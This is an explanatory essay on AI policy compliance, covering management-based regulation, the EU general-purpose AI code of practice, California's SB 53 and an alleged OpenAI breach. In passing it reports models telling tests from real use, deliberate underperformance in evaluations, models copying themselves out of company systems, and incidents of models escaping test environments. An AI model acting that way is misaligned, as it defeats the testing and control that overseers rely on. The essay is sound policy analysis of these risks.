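# Policy compliance as an AI safety strategy: what regulatory alignment means for developers and advocates

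## What compliance means and how it could make AI safer

Policy compliance, as an AI safety strategy, means reducing the risks of AI by getting the companies that build it to follow rules. Governments and other bodies write the rules, and companies change how they train, test and release their models. This makes the public safer if every step works. Much of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, which can perform many tasks, and especially the most capable models, which people worry could cause a catastrophe. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that California's law on these models covers risks including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, and AI systems that evade their developers' control.

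Legal rules of this kind are recent. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024. In 2025 the EU published a code of practice to help developers comply with the Act, and California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have also begun to write safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary. Compliance in AI has therefore often meant following a company's own commitments rather than the law.

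### Compliance and regulatory alignment

A developer complies when it does what a law, code or pledge requires and can show that it has done so. Records matter because without them, an outsider can't tell a company that ran every required test from one that ran none. A developer can also comply perfectly with a useless rule.

People use "regulatory alignment" to mean two things. One is a developer bringing its practice into line with the rules, say by hiring outside testers or rewriting its release procedure. The other is jurisdictions bringing their rules into line with one another. An example of the second is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide to generative AI, described by Bengio and colleagues, which is meant to bring the member states' policies closer together.

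Governments have several reasons to watch one another's rules. On his Northeastern University research page, the political scientist David Lazer describes states that regulate differently to compete for capital, states that benefit from sharing a standard because it opens foreign markets, and states that learn from what others have tried. Policy convergence, in which jurisdictions come to have similar rules, can make those rules stricter or looser, so it does not necessarily improve safety.

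In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) use the term "legal alignment" for AI systems themselves obeying the law. They distinguish this from regulating the people and companies that build AI.

### Three kinds of rule

A government that wants safer cars can order manufacturers to fit seat belts, which is a prescribed measure. It can order that the brakes stop the car within a set distance and leave the design to the engineers, which is a required result. It can also regulate how a company manages risk, as the United States does with food. A meat-processing plant must write a plan that identifies where contamination could arise, sets limits at the critical points, provides for monitoring and specifies what staff will do when a reading exceeds a limit. The plant chooses the limits itself. Rules that require a firm to write and follow its own risk plan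 are called management-based regulation.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) say the choice of rule depends on two conditions. If the government can measure the harm, or something closely tied to it, at reasonable cost, it can require results and let firms find the cheapest way to achieve them. If the firms are much alike and their technology is stable, it can work out a good method once and require every firm to use it. If neither condition holds, the government knows neither what to order nor whether it got what it wanted, and it may do best to have people inside the firm, who know more, work on the problem. Food safety fits that description because inspectors cannot see or smell microbes, and perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory reports back. Chemical accidents also fit because they are rare and can start in thousands of very different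 plants.

Frontier AI fits it too. The catastrophes that lawmakers have in mind are rare or have never happened, so a regulator cannot count them the way it counts emissions. Tests before release are an unreliable substitute. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is too varied and changes too fast for uniform, fixed rules, and that regulators can know less about it than developers do. One of their examples is a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model can still pick up race from zip codes and discriminate, and the ban may even stop developers from finding the problem.

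This explains why the current laws are designed as they are. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it. The EU code has its signatories set their own security goal, above a stated minimum. Coglianese and Crum see the same approach in the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. All of these regimes combine this approach with others. California also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which is a prescribed measure, and the AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Such combinations are common in other fields too. For example, the US Department of Agriculture adds limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its planning rules for meat.

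Management-based regulation relies on the firm's superior knowledge, though, and a firm can use that knowledge to hide hazards as well as to find them. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only an insider would spot may well be the ones an insider can most easily leave out of the plan. A regulator can specify in more detail what a plan must contain, but every added detail removes some of the flexibility that justified this kind of rule. If the requirements are vague, inspectors cannot tell whether a plan is adequate. The record in other industries is mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses, while Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought the gains too unreliable to make this the main approach to environmental protection.

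### Four conditions for lower risk

Compliance lowers risk only if the rule applies to the hazard (coverage), developers follow it (obedience), and following it lowers the risk (effect). Somebody also has to find out when developers break it (detection).

The total reduction in risk from rules is the share of risk they cover, multiplied by how often developers follow them and by how much following them reduces that risk. Suppose, for illustration, that rules cover 60% of the total risk from frontier AI, that developers follow them 70% of the time, and that following them halves the risk. Total risk then falls by 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%, so 79% of it remains even though none of the three figures is very low.

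With the same invented numbers, ten more percentage points of coverage would bring the reduction to 24.5%, ten more points of obedience to 24%, and ten more points of effect to 25.2%. Because the factors are multiplied, a reformer gains the most per point by raising the smallest one, but in practice points are not equally hard to gain. Widening coverage may take a new statute, while raising obedience may take only a few more inspectors. Raising one factor can also lower another. A stricter rule that lifts effect from 50% to 60% gains nothing if its cost leads more developers to ignore it and obedience drops from 70% to about 58%. The calculation also assumes that developers who ignore the rules are no more dangerous than the rest, which is probably optimistic.

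Nobody can fill in the real values with confidence, but there are some signs of where the problems are. Coverage depends first on the law's threshold for training compute. California's law applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and the EU's safety duties start at 10^25, so some developers are covered by the European rules but not by California's. Such thresholds work well as long as more training reliably means more capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what happens if capabilities start to come from other sources, in which case regulators would lose sight of much of the risk. This shift has partly begun. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an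 answer. Coverage also depends on which hazards the rules list. The EU code includes harmful manipulation, which is not among the risks that Kodama and Chen list for California.

There is even less evidence about the new laws' effects. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how the laws would change developers' practices or the risks. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that don't work if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

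### How detection works

Detection has no separate number in the calculation because it works mainly by raising obedience. A company deciding whether to follow a costly rule will weigh the cost against the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty times the chance that the regulator catches the breach. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs a developer $2 million more than it brings in, and that the fine for skipping it is $10 million. If the regulator catches one breach in ten, the expected penalty is $1 million, so the developer saves money by skipping the safeguard. If the regulator catches three in ten, the same fine gives an expected penalty of $3 million, so following the rule is cheaper. If better detection raised obedience from 70% to 90% in the earlier example, total risk would fall by 27% instead of 21%.

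Firms sometimes follow rules because doing so serves their own interests. A food company that makes its customers ill will not last long. Coglianese and Lazer include this overlap between private and public interest in their model, in which a firm first decides whether to plan seriously and then whether to carry out the plan. Sometimes the regulator needs to enforce only the planning, because a firm that has looked for problems will find it profitable to fix them. More often, they think, the firm gains too little from either step and the regulator has to check both. Enforcing only the second step can backfire, because it gives firms a reason not to look for problems they would then have to fix. Similarly, an AI developer that is legally bound by its own safety framework may be tempted to promise little in it.

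Detection of non-compliance in AI looked poor in 2025 and early 2026. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) states that regulators cannot verify developers' safety claims. Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers had limited information about how developers test and monitor their models, and that there were no standardised external audits of whether developers keep to their frameworks. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) want software to do the checking because they doubt that human checkers could ever keep up with AI systems, which may change as soon as a check is finished. They regard a wrong pass as an especially serious error because nobody repairs a system that has just passed. Their proposal is a research plan, and it depends on complete and truthful information about the system, which regulators now lack.

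### Who does what

Developers write the frameworks, run the tests and report incidents to regulators such as the European AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers may also undergo third-party audits, in which an independent body examines whether they do what their framework or the law says. These audits can help a regulator do more with limited resources, but as Coglianese and Lazer noted after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, auditors have a reason to be a little lenient with the clients who pay them.

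Advocacy groups cannot compel anyone, so they try to influence those who can. They draft bills and support them in legislatures, mostly to gain coverage. They comment on draft codes, where a change of wording can decide how much effect a rule has. Once rules exist, advocates can score companies against their promises, file complaints about apparent breaches and press regulators to enforce. This later work affects detection and obedience, and a group that stops when its bill passes leaves both to others. Employees matter too, since they often see a breach before anyone else could. Much of Kodama and Chen's guide, written at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tells employees what they may report, to whom, and with what protection against retaliation.

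### Symbolic compliance

A company can also practice symbolic compliance, which means producing the documents and offices a rule requires without changing the conduct the rule is meant to address. The idea comes mostly from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act. *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, discusses her 1992 article on the subject and explains that the Act banned discrimination but did not clearly define it. Employers therefore had to work out for themselves how to comply.

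Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, argues that companies' anti-discrimination policies were often largely symbolic. Virtually all companies now have one, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, and tend to earn less. Those gaps have other causes too, so they cannot by themselves prove the policies empty, and Edelman grants that the policies represent some progress. Edelman's more troubling claim is that judges came to infer fair treatment from the existence of a policy or training programme, without examining whether it worked. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, describe the mechanism. Organisations build internal procedures that resemble legal ones, courts recognise them, and the organisations gain legal protection. Firms therefore help to decide the meaning of the laws they are subject to.

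Management-based rules are especially vulnerable to this because they leave so much of the content to the firm. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms might treat planning as a "paper exercise" to avoid costly changes. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues that when customers and regulators look at documents and standard test results, an AI vendor can supply those without reducing harm. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) describes the same risk in voluntary promises to mark AI-generated content when there are no enforceable standards or independent oversight.

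In the arithmetic above, symbolic compliance means that developers usually follow the rules but doing so barely reduces risk. If coverage stayed at 60%, developers followed the rules 95% of the time, and following them cut the risk by only 5%, total risk would fall by less than 3%. A regulator who counted published frameworks would still see a success. To find out whether a framework had changed what developers did, the regulator would have to ask which releases it had delayed or changed.

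## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act regulates many kinds of AI, and only one of its chapters concerns developers of general-purpose models. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 covers every provider, which the Act defines as a company that develops such a model and puts it on the European market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that a provider has to document its model, give information to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes an exception for open-source developers, who can skip the documentation unless their model is among the most capable, but still need a copyright policy.

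Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act. The article states these duties in a few lines, without specifying which tests to run, how long to spend on them or how much risk is too much. The code of practice answers some of those questions and explains how developers should answer the rest.

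In July 2026 an amending law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose providers' duties. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the rules were postponed because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

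### How the code came about

Independent experts wrote the code in working groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and apply to all providers. The third chapter, Safety and Security, corresponds to Article 55 and matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

The experts circulated several drafts and revised each one after comments from AI companies, civil society and researchers. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment in writing on the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third draft followed in March, and the drafters planned separate workshops for providers before the final version. Advocates could therefore argue over individual measures, as could the companies that would have to carry them out. In a statement posted online by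 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, the safety chapter's drafters acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" but still consider the chapter the best framework of its kind.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with the voluntary commitments and practices of leading developers. The comparison is useful to advocates because a company can hardly call a measure unworkable if a competitor has already adopted it. It also makes it easier to see which parts of the code would change what developers do.

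### One developer's path through the safety chapter

If a company has signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* and is training a model that will be much better than its last one at finding software flaws, its duties come from the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025).

The company first writes a safety framework, which it has to finalise within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. In it, the company names the people responsible for managing risk, divides each major risk into tiers and describes the protections that each tier would require. For cyberattacks, a low tier might cover models that help a beginner use known hacking tools, and a high tier might cover models that can break into a well-defended network alone. The company chooses the tiers itself, but they have to be measurable, refer to the model's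 capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives companies a sample text to work from.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, receives the framework without redactions. At least once a year, the company must review whether the framework is still adequate and list any failures to follow it.

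Next the company identifies the systemic risks of the new model. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing control of the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

It also has to look for other risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It writes scenarios for each risk. One scenario for this model might be a criminal group using it to shut down hospitals.

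The company then tests the model. Because a company could get a reassuring result by testing badly, the code describes in detail how to test. Testers must be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. They must guard against the model deliberately underperforming, and they should have access to a version with few safeguards where appropriate. The drafters consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods.

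In addition to its own staff, the company must use qualified evaluators who do not depend on it financially or otherwise. It can go ahead without them if the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The company's model is clearly more capable than its predecessor, so the company would have to search for evaluators.

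The company uses the tests and other evidence to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate". Labels are easier to produce honestly when there is little evidence, but they are hard to compare between companies and hard to prove wrong.

The company now decides whether the risk is acceptable by applying the criteria in its framework, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or a safeguard fails. It may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back or restrict the model, add protections and repeat the assessment. This is the clearest case of management-based regulation in the code, because the company itself sets the limit on acceptable risk. Lenient criteria could pass unless the AI Office rejected the company's reasons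 for them.

If the tests show that the model can break into moderately defended networks, the company might train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and at first give access only to vetted security firms. These safeguards have to hold up against people trying to defeat them. The company must also protect the model from theft. At a minimum, it has to plan for insiders and for an outside group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It also has to judge whether to expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service, which could do far more. "Insiders" include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems, so the listed measures include sandboxes, isolated environments for running a model.

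A company should give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The report includes the test results, any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the Office can interpret the results for itself. If the Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim one first. The company doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model. It has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

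The code's template for assigning responsibility puts one senior executive in charge of monitoring risk and bars that person from also running research or products. The allocation of responsibility caused enough uncertainty that the European Commission published a report on how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with a detailed checklist.

After releasing a model, the company monitors it and gives some outside evaluators free access to it. The company must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules. It must also report serious incidents within a time limit that depends on the harm and starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

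| What the model's involvement led to | Time limit for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report analyzing the causes is due within 60 days of the resolution. These deadlines apply only if the company notices that its model was involved, so their usefulness depends on how well it monitors for incidents.

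### Who signed

Companies can voluntarily sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, whose duties are mandatory. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. According to EUbusiness, the Office planned to work especially closely in the first year with companies that adhered to the code.

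Samwald and colleagues state in the code's objectives that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. This is an important safeguard against symbolic compliance, because the AI Office can still find that a developer has not reduced its risks enough, even if the developer has signed the code and has every document on the list.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many smaller European firms. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

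Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit because the code is much more specific than Article 55. But that specificity also reduces legal uncertainty, and Meta's refusal left it with the same duties and less guidance on how to meet them. It has to convince the Commission that it complies through "alternative adequate means". The Commission's guidelines suggest that companies in this position compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the differences, so the code can influence even a company that rejects it.

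### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could advise providers but not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026 it has had enforcement powers, which it exercises through the AI Office. The Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

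The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (News, 2026), a Reuters interview, gives a maximum of 7%, but that figure applies to practices the Act bans outright.

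The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to providers. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. A legal article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but this cannot be right, because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used the powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) places the post on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

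One of the two sets of questions concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that in this set the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. Our imaginary company had to take all of these steps. TVN24 reports in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Commission sent guidance on outside evaluation along with the questions.

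The other set concerned copyright and training data. It went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered the Commission's informal questions.

Reports differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. Virkkunen later said, according to TVN24, that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions. Her account fits the Commission's statement, reported by Boursorama, that it had written to more than 30 companies on the two subjects together.

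The Commission did not name the companies that received requests, but on 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The Chinese companies are a useful test of the Act's coverage, since it applies to them whether or not they sign the code. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by early November the companies had replied and the Office was analysing their answers. The Office had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models escaped from test environments.

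### The case for dialogue

The Commission has tried to get compliance by talking to companies first. Before its enforcement powers took effect, an official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Mätzler describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. After the August requests, the Commission's spokesman called them simple requests for information and said that dialogue with all the companies was continuing (TecnoAndroid, *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*). Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

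There is a good case for this approach. Developers are more likely to volunteer a problem to an official who will help them fix it than to one who is looking for a reason to fine them. Many of the duties are also new, and honest companies can disagree about what an "appropriate" safety margin is. Fining a developer for guessing wrong before anyone had explained the right answer would mostly lead it to consult more lawyers. Cooperation also saves time for a small staff.

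But the copyright requests show the limits of dialogue, since some of the companies that received them had ignored informal questions without penalty. A formal request is harder to ignore because, according to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer, and the company then risks a fine if it still fails to reply. Mondaq adds that a provider can also be fined for an inaccurate or misleading answer. Dialogue therefore probably works best when companies know that formal requests and fines can follow. In early November, more than two months after the first requests, Virkkunen was still describing formal investigations as an option.

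According to etailment, the Office is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models, so that it doesn't rely only on what providers tell it. The law firm CMS describes a draft regulation on how such tests would work. Under the draft, the Commission could appoint independent experts and require a company to give access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers the model learns in training.

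### What advocates have done

Since the code was finished, European advocacy groups have worked mostly on enforcement. In summer 2026, before the Commission's new enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". The Trump administration was attacking the EU's digital rules at the time, and the signatories argued that the credibility of the whole system depended on the Commission's willingness to impose penalties.

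Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, explained the reasoning to Soares. Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years, and wanted the request on record early enough to influence the first decisions. SaferAI also wanted the Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. Touzet thought the Office could start with cyber risks but should not neglect biological risks or loss of control merely because nothing had visibly gone wrong there yet.

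The August requests partly matched this advice. They came three weeks after the powers took effect, and the safety questions went to about ten leading developers. It is hard to know how much the letter influenced the requests, because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer had given the Commission its own reasons to act.

Other advocacy is less visible. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published in November 2026, concerns the procedure for AI systems rather than for the underlying models. It recommended better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and equal treatment on time limits. An employee or customer who fears exposure may decide not to report a breach, which makes breaches harder to detect.

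The Commission has opened several channels for such reports. People who work with a provider can use a secure whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider. Anyone can use the general complaint tool, but the Commission describes it as being for reports about providers of AI systems. An advocacy group that suspects a breach of the rules for models may therefore do better to help an insider or a business customer report it.

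Advocates also have seats on the Advisory Forum, which advises on how to apply the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum's members elected two co-chairs for the next two years at their meeting on 16 November. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents commercial ones. The AI Office briefed the same meeting on its enforcement work. Members can question the officials who have the power to order investigations, although the forum can't order one itself.

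Also in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with its full range of powers, from testing models to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They argued that the EU should be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests.

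This seems right to me as a description of the weakest point in the code, though it needs qualifying.

Outside evaluators and random samples help the AI Office check a developer's account. But the developer normally chooses the evaluators, and five samples from a test cannot show whether the testers tried hard enough. If our imaginary company reported that its model had failed to break into a well-defended network, the Office could be sure only by repeating the test. A company could also avoid the safety duties altogether by undercounting its training compute, because those duties depend on the EU's compute threshold.

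Verification on that scale requires staff, and a Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Pour Demain had earlier judged the planned staffing inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

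## California's law and the safety frameworks developers write for themselves

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets each large developer decide how to manage the worst risks of its models, but the developer must publish its approach, and the state can fine it for not following that approach. SB 53 has no detailed instructions on testing like those in the EU code.

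Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the new bill's sponsors as the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

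### Who has to comply

The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward this total as well as the original training run, but not the computing power a model uses to answer questions.

Companies above that line are frontier developers. Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year are large frontier developers. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, as do the state's fines. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the most capable models without having to write a safety framework. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies might later pose catastrophic risks, and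 that it might then need to pass another law.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading the control of its developer or user, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carried out without meaningful human oversight. The definition would not cover a chatbot that harmed thousands of people by giving them bad medical advice one at a time.

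### A plan the developer must keep

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic, the protections it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside testers to assess risk, and the risks of using its models inside the company. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. For example, a developer can use outside testers sparingly if it describes that honestly.

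A developer might write in its safety framework that outside testers will have three weeks with every new model before release. California doesn't require that commitment, but if the developer then releases a model after two weeks, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework. If the developer also announces that it followed the framework, it may have committed a second violation, because large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance.

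The statute excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for a developer failing to follow its framework, so one that honestly misread its own promise could still be liable for breaking it.

The developer can also change the promise. If three weeks proves inconvenient, it can cut the period to one week, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, so under the law a developer can fairly easily withdraw a promise that would be risky to break.

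### What outsiders and officials can see

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the release date, the intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card, the long document on tests and safeguards that developers such as OpenAI already publish with a new model.

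Some risks arise before release, while the company's own staff are using the model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot request these summaries, because the law exempts them from the state's public records act. Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they left out and why, and keep the full text for five years.

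Employees can fill some of these gaps. The law bars frontier developers from punishing employees, or using contracts to silence them, for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

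An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that their report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the channel as a requirement for all frontier developers, but the statute requires it only of large ones.

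The fines are small. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. The EU's maximum for a company of that size is about fifteen times as high and, unlike California's, rises with revenue. A developer could commit several violations at once, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law is still unclear about what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Fines alone are therefore unlikely to deter a company that stands to gain much from an early release. A public finding that it broke its own safety promises might hurt it more, through the loss of customers, staff or goodwill from regulators.

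### The first alleged breach

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out which capabilities OpenAI considers dangerous and the safeguards they require. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without some of those safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

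The dispute is about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For High cybersecurity capability, the table has columns for the capability, the harm it could cause and the safeguards. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", which means guarding against the model working against OpenAI while its staff use it widely. That column contains no further condition. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the harm column, in a sentence about models that could get around OpenAI's restrictions and so undermine its other precautions.

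OpenAI argued that the condition applies to the safeguards too. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

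The Midas Project's reading of the table fits the text better than OpenAI's. A second table in the same document already includes a suggested report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any category. If OpenAI were right, the cybersecurity entry would add little to that. OpenAI's reading still makes some sense, because it is reasonable to worry mainly about models that can act alone for long. Other models are less likely to succeed in sabotaging their developer.

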